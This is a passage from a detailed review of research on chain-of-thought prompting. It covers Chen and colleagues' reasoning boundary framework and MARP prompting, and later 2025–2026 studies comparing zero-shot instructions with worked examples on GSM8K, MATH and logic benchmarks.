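Chen and colleagues fit the law's weights and offsets for each task on a development set, a collection of problems separate from the test set. If a dataset has none, they use 20% of the test set. The constants then stay fixed for that task and prompting strategy. With two skills there are four constants, so the formula can fit many patterns of results. Good agreement after fitting is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a prediction made in advance. When the fit uses test problems, some of the agreement comes from the fitting itself unless those problems are left out of the comparison.

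After fixing the constants, they find the boundary by binary search. They test a level in the middle of the range, move up if accuracy is high enough and down if it is not, and repeat on the remaining half. For problems of 1 to 16 steps, this takes four or five tests. The search works only if accuracy falls steadily with difficulty, because a dip in the middle of the range would send it the wrong way.

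In the search, the 90% boundary is the point at which "the accuracy of all problems below that boundary approaches 90%". This most naturally means the average accuracy over all the easier problems, which differs from accuracy at the boundary itself. In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy is at least 90% up to three steps and 74% at four. But the average over problems of one to four steps, with equal numbers of each, is 90.5%, so the averaging rule would put the boundary at four steps. Over all six levels, the average is still 66%, so the same rule could never give a 10% boundary here.

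Applied to two skills at once, the procedure produces a line on a chart instead of a single number. Once the constants are fixed, the formula can assign each problem a value based on its number of steps and its largest calculation, and the search can look for a cut-off in those values. With weights of 1 and offsets of 0, a cut-off of 2 passes through problems with 3 steps and a calculation of size 6, which are the model's two separate boundaries. It also passes through problems with 2.5 steps and a calculation of size 10, beyond the model's calculation boundary of 6, and it counts every problem of two steps or fewer as feasible, however large the calculation. Suitable offsets can bend the line back, but then the offsets determine its position rather than the combination of the two boundaries.

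The search uses chain of thought with three worked examples in the prompt by default. Chen and colleagues state that zero-shot and few-shot settings share the same boundaries, which assumes that worked examples don't extend what a model can do. That assumption would be badly wrong on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 needed examples of a method, but it matters less for mathematics with the models of 2024.

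## 2024 to 2025: tests of the reasoning boundary framework

Finding a model's reasoning boundary requires problems that range from easy to impossible for that model. GSM8K problems have at most eight steps and mostly small numbers, so Chen and colleagues built BigGSM, a set of 610 word problems that take 1 to 16 steps. GPT-4 wrote story templates with blanks for the numbers. The team corrected the templates, cut them into segments that can repeat to make a problem longer, and filled the blanks with numbers up to 100,000. Three experts then checked the problems.

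Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was no longer a leading model even in 2024, so its limits are now of historical interest. Chen and colleagues measured calculation and planning separately. For calculation, they gave the model bare arithmetic with random whole numbers. For planning, they asked it for a solution plan and judged by hand whether the steps were right. Accuracy was above 90% for products up to about 220,000 and for plans of fewer than two steps. It was below 10% for products above 2 million and for plans of more than four steps.

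The model added and subtracted accurately up to about 10¹⁵, so Chen and colleagues treated multiplication as the limit on calculation. The model planned better when it wrote its plans as code.

The planning figures are hard to reconcile with the model's scores on whole problems. With a calculator, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 71.64% of BigGSM. If a right answer needs a right plan, and the model plans correctly at most 10% of the time above four steps, then at least 68% of the problems must take four steps or fewer, even if the model solved all of those. Chen and colleagues wanted problems spread evenly by number of steps, which would put only a quarter of them in that range. The mismatch may arise because their annotators counted the steps the model wrote, and a model can put several operations into one step.

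Planning accuracy also falls too steeply for independent errors alone to explain it. If the model planned each step correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the problem's length, it would get 59% of five-step plans right. Accuracy below 10% suggests that each step gets harder as the problem gets longer, which is some evidence for a real limit.

To test the combination law, Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difficulty of each skill and drew the law's 90% and 10% lines on the chart. They did this for formulas such as (1 + 2) × 3 − 4, for BigGSM and for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For HotpotQA, the two difficulties were the number of facts to connect and the number of named entities at each link. They also tried medical questions and mathematics in several languages, and report that the lines matched the data every time. But they fitted the law's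 constants to each task, give no measure of the error, and don't compare the law with any other formula, so the charts can't show whether it does better than the simpler rule that the weakest skill sets the limit.

### Raising a boundary or changing the route

Under the framework, a method can raise accuracy either by raising a boundary or by changing how the model reaches the answer so that the problem falls within the existing boundaries.

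Tools raise the calculation boundary, as the example of the perfect calculator showed. Program-of-thought prompting also raises it, because the model writes its whole solution as code and a computer runs it. Chen and colleagues argue that this raises the planning boundary too, since code expresses the logic more compactly than sentences do.

Complex CoT uses worked examples with more and smaller steps, which makes each calculation easier but the plan longer. Least-to-most prompting has the model split the question into sub-questions and answer them in order. Each sub-question needs little planning, but the model also has to plan the split.

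Chen and colleagues' own method, minimum acceptable reasoning path prompting (MARP), is designed to use the fewest steps the model can manage. It prompts the model to do as many operations as possible in each step, up to five, and to keep products below 150,000, a little under the model's 90% boundary for multiplication. MARP also rewrites the worked examples to match. In one from Qin and colleagues' slides, Leo spends 25 minutes on the first part of his homework and twice as long on the second, and he has two hours for all three parts. The original solution takes four steps: 25 × 2 = 50, 25 + 50 = 75, 60 × 2 = 120 and 120 − 75 = 45. The rewritten one takes two: 25 + 25 × 2 = 75 and 2 × 60 − 75 = 45.

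With GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigGSM, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens in prompt | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot CoT | 57.00 ± 0.93 | 780 | 97 |
| CoT with tools | 71.64 ± 0.66 | 688 | 130 |
| Program-of-thought | 78.25 ± 1.09 | 657 | unclear |
| Least-to-most | 58.25 ± 3.28 | 680 | 176 |
| Complex CoT | 59.78 ± 0.60 | 1,111 | 132 |
| CoT with MARP | 64.37 ± 2.24 | 614 | 95 |
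| Program-of-thought with MARP | 80.55 ± 2.40 | 576 | 76 |

The spreads come mainly from varying the temperature. Chen and colleagues report 78.25 ± 1.09 as both the accuracy and the token count for program-of-thought, so the token count is probably a copying error.

Tools and programs brought by far the largest gains. Tools solved about 89 more problems than ordinary CoT, and programs about 130 more. MARP solved about 45 more. When MARP is combined with programs, its advantage is 2.3 points, which is smaller than the spread of the result. The advantage of least-to-most over ordinary CoT is also smaller than the spread. MARP saves tokens almost entirely in the prompt, because its examples are shorter, while the model's answers barely shrink.

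The gain from tools is surprisingly large given the calculation boundary. Chen and colleagues put the range of calculation in BigGSM at 6 to 300,000. If these figures are the largest products, GPT-3.5-Turbo should get nearly every calculation right more than 90% of the time. Errors that accumulate over a long problem are therefore a likelier explanation for the gain than single calculations that are too hard. A model that is 95% accurate on each calculation gets four in a row right only 81% of the time. The law measures calculation by the largest single product in a problem, so it reflects this effect only indirectly, through the number of steps.

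Complex CoT encourages more steps and MARP encourages fewer, yet both scored above ordinary CoT. The framework can explain either result as greater strain on calculation or on planning. Predicting the best number of steps in advance would be a stronger test, but Chen and colleagues did not try this. In the results they pooled from earlier papers, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as the examples grew longer, while accuracy on SingleEq, a set of problems that mostly need one step, fell throughout. This fits a trade-off between calculation and planning, but it does not show that the law gives the right balance.

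They also tried MARP on three datasets with little or no arithmetic. The results table lists accuracies above 100, evidently because its headings are in the wrong order. If the last column is the accuracy, MARP raised it from 26.5% to 28.7% on HotpotQA, from 48.9% to 69.4% on medical questions and from 63.9% to 74.1% on StrategyQA. A cap on the size of products cannot explain gains on such questions, so something else in the prompt must have helped, perhaps the shorter examples.

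### Whether zero-shot and few-shot prompts share boundaries

Chen and colleagues claim that zero-shot and few-shot settings share one set of boundaries. Testing this would require repeating their three-example search without examples and comparing the two sets of cut-offs, but they report no such search. Their table of BigGSM results also has no row for zero-shot CoT, so readers can't tell from it whether examples raised accuracy on BigGSM.

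The tests measured how the model performed without examples on problems already sorted into regions. Correct reasoning was 29.2% more common in the feasible region than in the others, and accuracy in the infeasible region was about 9.5%. So problems that are easy with examples tend to be easy without them. This would also be true if examples raised both boundaries by two steps, because the order of difficulty would stay the same.

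Whether the claim can be true depends on what "difficulty" means. Leo's homework problem takes four steps in the original solution and two in the rewritten one. If its difficulty is the number of steps in the solution the model writes, rewriting the examples made the problem easier and did not move the boundary. Chen and colleagues describe MARP this way. The idea of a shared boundary is then nearly impossible to refute, because they can attribute any gain from examples to a better solution path.

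If a problem's difficulty doesn't depend on how the model solves it, then a prompt that raises accuracy on problems of a given difficulty can raise the boundary, by the framework's definition. MARP raised accuracy on the same 610 problems by 7.4 points, so it probably moved at least one cut-off. On this reading, a different set of examples would give a different boundary, and there would be no reason to expect the zero-shot and few-shot boundaries to match.

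The first reading also has a practical drawback. Someone who wants to know whether a model can handle a 12-step problem doesn't yet have the model's solution, so a boundary measured in the model's own steps can't be used until the model has tried the problem.

MARP changes both the instruction and the examples. Chen and colleagues did not test the rewritten examples without the new instruction on BigGSM, or the instruction without examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 7.4 points.

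### Tests of the three regions

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the feasible, partly feasible and infeasible regions differ in ways that their definitions don't already imply. In one check, which used self-consistency, accuracy rose markedly in the partly feasible region as they combined more sampled answers, but did not improve in the infeasible region. They compare the partly feasible case to a person with moderate confidence who needs to build a consensus.

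The arithmetic of voting leads to much the same pattern. Suppose a model answers a problem five times, independently, and the right answer needs at least three votes. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right 68% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, the vote is right about 0.1% of the time. At 95%, there is little room for improvement. In real voting, the right answer can win with two votes if the wrong answers all differ, but voting still can't make a model reliable if it is almost always wrong. The regions are defined by accuracy, so voting will affect them differently whatever the cause of the errors.

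The claim that models have "self-awareness" of their boundaries is based on another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo invent problems and solve them. Over 65% of the results fell in the feasible region. But most word problems in circulation are short and use small numbers, so a model that writes typical problems will mostly write easy ones, even without information about its own ability. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could ask a weak model and a strong one for problems each can only just solve, then check whether the strong model's problems are harder.

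In *RBF++*, which reports the 2025 version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues note that the few invented problems in the infeasible region all had special values, such as 25,000 × 1,000. That product, 25 million, is more than ten times the 2 million at which GPT-3.5-Turbo usually failed, but computing it only requires adding zeros. The size of a product is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to compute.

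In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues extended the measurements to 25 models and found that models with higher boundaries also scored higher on standard mathematics tests. This correlation is reassuring but unsurprising, since boundaries are computed from accuracy on mathematics problems. More surprisingly, every open model had a 90% boundary of zero, meaning it got more than 10% of even the easiest problems wrong. The 10% boundary rose with the number of parameters.

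### Reasoning models

By 2025, the main question was how reinforcement learning had affected these limits. Developers use it to train reasoning models by rewarding outputs that reach correct answers. Chen and colleagues built a harder set, BigGSM++, much as they had built the first, but did not state its size. They used it to test DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its base model DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Their tests of both versions of the framework covered 38 models and 13 tasks in total.

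Their accounts of the result do not agree with each other:

| Account | 10% boundary | 90% boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, on OpenAI's o1 | higher than in earlier models | almost three times that of other models |
| Slides for the 2024 paper | large, steady improvement | large, non-linear gains from reinforcement learning |
| *RBF++*, introduction | rose 100-fold | barely changed |
| *RBF++*, results, DeepSeek-R1 | improved | improved, in balance with the 10% boundary |
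| *RBF++*, results, o3-mini | the main improvement | little improvement |

All five accounts report that the 10% boundary rose, but they conflict over the 90% boundary, which matters more to anyone who wants reliable answers. According to the introduction to *RBF++*, reinforcement learning hardly affected the 90% boundary. The paper's results section reports an unusually strong effect on it, then describes different results for two models. The introduction's summary fits o3-mini but not DeepSeek-R1.

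The results text contains only one figure, a factor of nearly 100 between DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, and the sentence is so garbled that the factor could apply to either boundary. The introduction applies it to the 10% boundary. The text gives no boundary values for either reasoning model, so readers cannot use its numbers to settle the disagreement. The factor most likely refers to the size of products, where a hundredfold increase means two more digits. A model that writes out long multiplication digit by digit could plausibly gain that much. A hundredfold increase in planning steps would be far more remarkable.

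Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two models to explain scores on other tests. They cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 beat o3-mini on MATH, while o3-mini did as well or better on AIME, a harder American school competition. They argue that MATH scores depend more on problems a model can solve reliably, and AIME scores on problems it can solve occasionally. The explanation fits these scores, but they proposed it after the scores were known, and it covers only two models and two tests.

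### Problems with images

In 2025, Chen and colleagues also added problems that include images. They tested GPT-4o on M3CoT, a set of such problems in science, commonsense and mathematics. For the skills they could not measure, they used the constant described earlier, and they again report that the results match the law.

The methods that had helped with text did not carry over:

| Prompt (GPT-4o on M3CoT) | Accuracy (%) |
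|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT | 68.68 |
| Least-to-most | 65.88 |
| Complex CoT | 66.95 |
| MARP | 67.82 |
| MARP++ | 73.77 |

Program-of-thought also did worse than ordinary CoT, with 7% more errors within steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to code being poorly suited to visual reasoning. Least-to-most produced more than ten sub-questions in over 43% of cases, which they say overloaded the model's planning. These explanations are plausible, but the framework explained program-of-thought's success on text just as easily, so it gives little guidance on how a method will do on a new task.

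MARP++, the new prompt, sets limits for each skill. It tells the model to use fewer than 15 steps with at most five operations in each, spread difficult images over several steps, and stay within what it knows. It scored 5.1 points above ordinary CoT. On mathematics alone, the original MARP also helped, but those subsets are small. In number theory, for instance, the percentages correspond to 5 right answers with ordinary CoT and 7 with MARP, apparently out of 21.

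The image tests suggest that MARP's gains on text may have come from its rewritten examples. Chen and colleagues describe these tests as zero-shot, although complex CoT normally relies on examples. If MARP did run without examples, its instructions alone left the model 0.9 points below ordinary CoT on M3CoT, whereas instructions and rewritten examples together had added 7.4 points on BigGSM. This is weak evidence because the model and the questions also changed.

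### Work by other groups

No other group appears to have replicated either paper or published a detailed criticism of the framework. The closest independent evidence comes from Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who also divide mathematical reasoning into planning and calculation but do not test the framework. They measured the rate $p$ at which each model got single GSM8K calculations right. If a problem takes $n$ calculations, the chance of getting them all right is $p^n$, and averaging this over the problems gives the accuracy the model should reach if it never planned wrongly. They then gave the models plans written by GPT-4.

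| Model | Single calculations right (%) | Expected with perfect planning (%) | Actual accuracy (%) | Accuracy with GPT-4's plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.5 | 58.3 | 26.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 89.9 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.9 | 94.4 | 77.3 | 89.2 |

The expected accuracy of 94.4% in the GPT-3.5-Turbo row is too low. Even with eight calculations, it should be above 99%, because $0.999^8$ is 99.2%. Correcting it would strengthen Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that planning limits these models more than calculation does.

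Their experiment complements the one on tools, because a calculator removes calculation errors and leaves the planning to the model, whereas a borrowed plan leaves it only the calculation. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 14.6 points from tools on BigGSM and 11.9 from plans on GSM8K, so both skills limited it, and which one limited it more probably depended on the size of the numbers. These results support the framework's basic idea that separate skills jointly limit a model. They don't specifically support the combination law, because multiplying the chances of success in each skill would also produce gains from both kinds of help.

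## 2025 to 2026: the bare instruction matches or beats worked examples

Chen and colleagues claimed, but did not test, that worked examples leave a model's limits unchanged. Other researchers have since tested a related claim, that examples no longer make strong models more accurate on mathematics. Sprague and colleagues' averages had provided evidence for this in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues focused on it in a June 2025 preprint, revised in January 2026.

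### Adding examples to the instruction

They tested open models on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, using Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Every prompt contained the instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer. In the few-shot prompts, this instruction followed each example question as well as the test question.

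The experiment therefore measures what examples add to the instruction. In 2022, they added about 11 points for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K. The experiment included no answer-only prompt, so it does not show whether chain-of-thought prompting improves on asking for the answer directly.

OpenCompass, the public evaluation toolkit that Cheng and colleagues used, scores GSM8K by taking the last number in a reply as the answer, so it can miss a correct answer in the box. Another toolkit, Open-Instruct, uses the same rule. Under this rule, prompts with examples consistently beat the instruction alone. When the team changed the script to read the number in the box, the instruction alone scored higher than any of the few-shot prompts.

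That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. The correction would probably have raised the few-shot scores less, since a model that imitates examples ending in "So the answer is 6" also tends to stop there. Their later experiments are better evidence because they used the corrected script for every prompt.

They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while keeping the old script. Accuracy fell as they masked the questions, then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is", at which point it was back at the uncorrected zero-shot level. The examples had mostly shown the models where to put the final number, and the old script gave credit based on that placement.

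### Better examples

A fixed set of eight examples might be a poor choice, so Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight from the training data. The simplest were to choose at random or to take the questions most similar to the test question. Others favoured long solutions, variety, or a balance of relevance and variety, and two searched for a set that was good as a whole. With the corrected script, most of these prompts did no better than the instruction alone, and some did worse.

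Changing the number of examples did not help much either. With Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, examples with long solutions sometimes beat the bare instruction on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points, or two or three problems. On MATH, which is harder and leaves more room for improvement, nearly every few-shot prompt scored below the instruction.

Worked examples still significantly improved three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and original Qwen, both from 2023. But Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best with only the instruction, so size alone doesn't determine whether examples help. Newer models have probably seen far more step-by-step solutions in training, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. They compare this to how people rely on worked examples less as they learn a subject.

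Ordinary examples may be too easy for a strong model. To test this, the team replaced the solutions with ones written by stronger models, either Qwen2.5-Max or the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one solution, R1 works out how long a mother and daughter need for a 360-piece puzzle, rereading the question and checking each rate before answering one hour. The team hoped that models might pick up this habit of checking. They used at most four of R1's solutions because they are long.

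These examples generally beat the ordinary ones, and a few prompts beat the instruction alone. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, did better on MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max. But the improvements over the instruction were small and inconsistent, and the models did not learn to check their work from the examples.

### Whether strong models ignore the examples

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of examples and rely on the instruction. Their evidence comes from noise tests and attention maps.

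The noise tests replaced half of the words in the example solutions with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better with half of the words replaced by "XXX". But clean examples had not raised these models' accuracy above the zero-shot level, so there was almost no gain for noise to remove. The noisy prompts also kept the example questions and the repeated instruction, so the models still saw what kind of problem to expect and how to present the answer.

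The attention maps are weaker evidence. Attention weights determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position, and the weights at each position add up to one. In the maps for Qwen2.5 7B, the weights on the examples are low while the model writes its answer. But eight examples contain many tokens, so small weights can add up to a large share. A thousand example tokens with a weight of 0.0005 each would together receive half of the total, though each would look negligible on a map.

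The main map also shows only one attention head in the last layer, for one randomly chosen problem. By that layer, the question and instruction tokens may already contain information from the examples, picked up in earlier layers. An appendix shows the average over heads for every layer, and the weights are low there too. But there is no map for a model that did benefit from examples, such as Llama 2 7B. If its weights were equally low, low weights could not explain why examples help one model and not another.

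Other results in the same paper count against the claim that models ignore the content of examples. Examples with solutions from R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than ordinary ones. Ministral 8B also seems to have copied an oversimplified style of reasoning from its examples, which made them less useful.

Llama 3.1 8B's errors on GSM8K are harder to interpret. Its score barely changed when it got eight examples, but half of its errors with examples were on problems it solved without them, and vice versa. Cheng and colleagues think this happens because the examples subtly change the model's internal activations and its line of reasoning.

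That may be right, but the same counts could arise even if the examples contained no useful or harmful information. Suppose that about 365 of the 1,319 problems are so borderline that almost any change to the prompt makes the outcome a coin toss, and that the model always solves the rest. Two prompts would then both fail about 91 problems, and each would also fail about 91 that the other solved, which almost exactly matches the observed counts. Other mixtures of easy, hard and borderline problems would fit too, including one in which the examples do teach the model to solve some problems and mislead it on others.

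To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model several different sets of worked examples, and also irrelevant text of the same length, and count how many outcomes change each time. If irrelevant text changes as many outcomes as worked examples do, the model is merely sensitive to its prompt. If some problems flip in the same direction with every set of examples, the model is probably learning something from them.

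Evidence from a different task suggests that the same model does use the content of examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative, with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. They then edited the example reviews to flip the sentiment, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Although every example was still correct, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy much less. The edited reviews barely affected the largest models in two newer families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

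*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also contradicts the claim that examples are useless. It reports that examples with reasoning steps beat the bare instruction, and that models copied the examples' structure and vocabulary. Examples from unrelated tasks, such as coin flips and questions about sport, sometimes worked almost as well as examples from the right task. This supports one of Cheng and colleagues' claims, that the form of an example can matter more than its subject.

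### Three models on GSM8K

Pushkin and colleagues independently studied the same question in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (August 2026). They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K: Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples at random from the training set and averaged the results over ten draws. The table gives the best score for each kind of prompt.

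| Prompt | Mathstral (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone (free-form) | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Model's own free-form solutions as examples | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Model's own solutions, written after the instruction, as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The instruction alone beat dataset examples for all three models, even though the comparison favoured the examples. Their score is the best of 20 combinations of number of examples, wording and extraction method, while the instruction was tried once. The margin was 11.9 points (about 157 problems) for Mathstral, 3.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 points (about 15 problems) for Llama. Given the noise on GSM8K, the Llama result is better described as a tie.

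The 87.6% for Qwen comes from the paper's results table. The text says that dataset examples never took Qwen above 83.4%, but 83.4% is the best score with only one of the two answer extraction methods. The text's 74.1% for Mathstral is also the best score with that method. The text therefore implies that the bare problem beat examples by 5.2 points for Qwen, while the gap in the table is 1.0.

Mathstral lost ten points when given worked examples, which is the strongest evidence in either study that examples can do harm. A ceiling effect can't explain a drop in score, and neither can the model ignoring its examples. Mistral had reported 77.1% for Mathstral, which Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce, but even that figure is 9 points below the score with the instruction.

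Prompting with only the problem worked well for Mathstral and Qwen but not for Llama, and one problem in the paper illustrates why. Someone has 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The question is how much water the mixture contains. Mathstral worked through it in steps and got the correct answer, 15 litres. Llama answered "16 liters" before reasoning, reached 15 while justifying that answer, then returned to 16, so its reasoning came too late to help.

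The instruction raised Llama's score by 14.1 points and the other two models' by only 2.3 each, presumably because Llama needs prompting to put the steps first, while the others usually do so anyway. Pushkin and colleagues expect that as models improve, even the instruction will stop helping, but in their own results it still helped all three models.

### How extraction changed the scores

Pushkin and colleagues scored the dataset examples in two ways. One method looks for the final number after four hash marks, the format of GSM8K's own solutions. The other asks the model to state its final answer as a single number. Both score the same solutions, so any difference between them comes from extraction alone. For Qwen, without an instruction about the format, the results were as follows:

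| Number of dataset examples | Hash-mark rule (%) | Replies with no valid answer under the rule (%) | Asking for the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

Qwen's score under the hash-mark rule rose from 3.0% to 81.1% as examples were added, but it already solved most of the problems with one example and just rarely wrote the hash marks. When the team asked for the answer instead, accuracy hardly changed between one example and eight, and was lowest with sixteen. Llama showed the same pattern, scoring 10.6% with one example under the rule and 78.0% when asked for the answer.

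An instruction to use the dataset's answer format fixed the extraction problem, raising Qwen's one-example score under the rule from 3.0% to 83.3%. But when the team asked for the answer, the same instruction lowered that score from 86.9% to 83.4%, and also lowered Qwen's score with every other number of examples. Mathstral gained about a point with the instruction.

Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model to write steps, but they also require it to adopt someone else's style and format, which can interfere with solving the problem. A model that already writes good steps doesn't need the guidance but can still be distracted. Qwen's worse performance with the format instruction fits this account, but the experiments don't separate the effect of style from other differences between human and model solutions, such as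 length.

### Steps still matter

*STEM* (2025) similarly reports that zero-shot prompts without a chain-of-thought instruction beat few-shot CoT on GSM8K and MATH, for models of several sizes. It suggests that without the instruction, a model may work through all the steps internally and so avoid mistakes in writing them down.

That explanation is unlikely, at least for models of the size Pushkin and colleagues tested. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared written steps with direct answering on 800 problems from each dataset. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 23.1% on GSM8K answering directly and 91.1% with steps. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 13.8% and 73.6%. On MATH, steps raised Qwen from 16.8% to 84.3% and Llama from 4.7% to 63.3%. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, steps added nothing for Qwen and 3.3 points for Llama.

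These models can't do most of this mathematics without writing out steps, so a model that scores highly when given only the problem has almost certainly written them out. The newer results show that strong models need less help to start a chain of thought, but don't suggest that they can do without one.

### Examples in the model's own words

The best few-shot results in the study by Pushkin and colleagues came from examples that each model had written itself. The team prompted each model with "Let's think step by step" on all of the roughly 7,500 training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and drew examples from those. This resembles Auto-CoT from 2022, except that Auto-CoT does not need the correct answers.

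With sixteen such examples, Llama scored 84.4%, 3.0 points above the instruction and 5.1 above sixteen dataset examples. With one to eight examples, it scored between 81.1% and 82.0%, within 0.6 points of the instruction, so most of the advantage comes from the sixteen-example setting. Qwen gained 0.7 points over the instruction at best, and Mathstral lost 0.6. Solutions that Llama wrote without the instruction made worse examples than the dataset's own, probably because many of them put the answer before the reasoning. Automatically removing rambling or incomplete solutions helped only with these examples, by up to 2.2 points.

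Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, also found that a model's own solutions work better as examples than the dataset's solutions or a stronger model's, even when some of the model's own answers are wrong. The advantage was smaller for more capable models. Solutions in a model's usual style may be easier for it to follow. Auto-CoT also tolerated errors in its examples.

Their main experiment increased the number of examples to as many as 128. On classification tasks, more examples steadily improved models without special training in reasoning. On mathematics and detective stories, the same models gave unstable results, and extra examples often lowered accuracy. Even the larger Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on mathematics. The reasoning models, by contrast, generally improved.

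Choosing the examples most similar to the test question did not help with reasoning tasks either. Averaged over five models, they did worse than the least similar examples and worse than an unselected set. Two problems can look alike but need different methods, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the chef's potatoes. Chung and colleagues shuffled each set of examples five times and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more between orders as the sets grew. A published score for a single order can therefore be misleading, especially with a long prompt.

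*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, up to 27 billion parameters for Gemma 3 and 72 billion for Qwen2.5, and found some benefit from examples on GSM8K. One prompt added a single worked example to a step-by-step instruction, choosing the most similar question that the model had already answered correctly. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the 11 models.

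Two models account for nearly all of the average gain. Qwen2.5 0.5B rose from 24.8% to 40.2%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B from 50.3% to 69.4%. The other nine models gained only 0.1 points on average. Among them, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B gained 2.8 and 2.7 points, while Gemma 3 1B lost 7.6.

Some of these gains may again come from answer extraction. The study's script marked a reply wrong unless the answer was between a pair of special tags. Every retrieved example showed the tags, because the script had accepted it as correct. A model that sometimes left out the tags would therefore score higher with an example even if its reasoning were no better. A count of replies without tags, like the one Pushkin and colleagues give for hash marks, would show whether this explains some of the gains.

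### Explaining mistakes instead of showing solutions

Avsian and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different kind of help, explanations of the model's own errors. They collected a model's errors on training problems, grouped similar ones and had people explain a typical error from each group. The annotators rewrote each explanation until the model corrected its answer when given the explanation. GPT-4o mini then condensed the 4 to 11 successful explanations into many summaries, and an automatic method chose one, 162 tokens long on average, to include in every prompt.

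On GSM8K, the summaries raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over zero-shot CoT. The gains tended to be larger for the bigger Qwen models. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 92.1% to 96.4%, which removed more than half of its errors. What went into the prompt mattered a great deal:

| Added to the prompt | Average change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|
| Summary of explanations that had corrected the model | +1.5 |
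| Summary of the correct solutions | −2.1 |
| The explanations themselves, without a summary | −6.0 |
| Summary of unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −8.3 |

Strong models can therefore still benefit from prompt text, as long as it addresses mistakes they make. An ordinary worked example mostly shows how to solve a problem that the model could have solved anyway. But writing text that targets mistakes requires people who can diagnose them, and several ways of adding apparently relevant text made the models perform worse than a bare instruction did. Self-consistency, which needs no annotators, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points on average, though it takes several times as much computation.

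The summaries helped much more on the study's other tasks. They raised scores by 8.7 points on CounterBench, which tests reasoning about hypothetical changes, and by 11.8 points on ReasonIF, which tests whether a model's reasoning obeys a given constraint. Retrieved worked examples also helped more on these two tasks than on GSM8K, with gains of 5.6 and 8.1 points respectively.

### Logic, dates and other tasks

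GSM8K leaves strong models little room to improve. Qwen2.5 7B scores 90.9%, so it misses about 120 problems, and up to 26 of the test problems may be faulty if Cobbe and colleagues' estimate is right. MATH is harder, but both datasets contain the kind of mathematics that developers have trained models on extensively. Tasks where models do worse are a better test of whether worked examples still help.

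The clearest counter-evidence comes from ProverQA, a set of logic problems in ordinary language. Qiu, Peng and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts with eight worked examples that included reasoning steps. They also ran a version in which every example contained distracting facts and had its premises in a different order, with the reasoning and the answer unchanged. The results on the hardest problems, averaged over five runs for the prompts with examples, were:

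| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Eight examples (%) | Eight examples with distractions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

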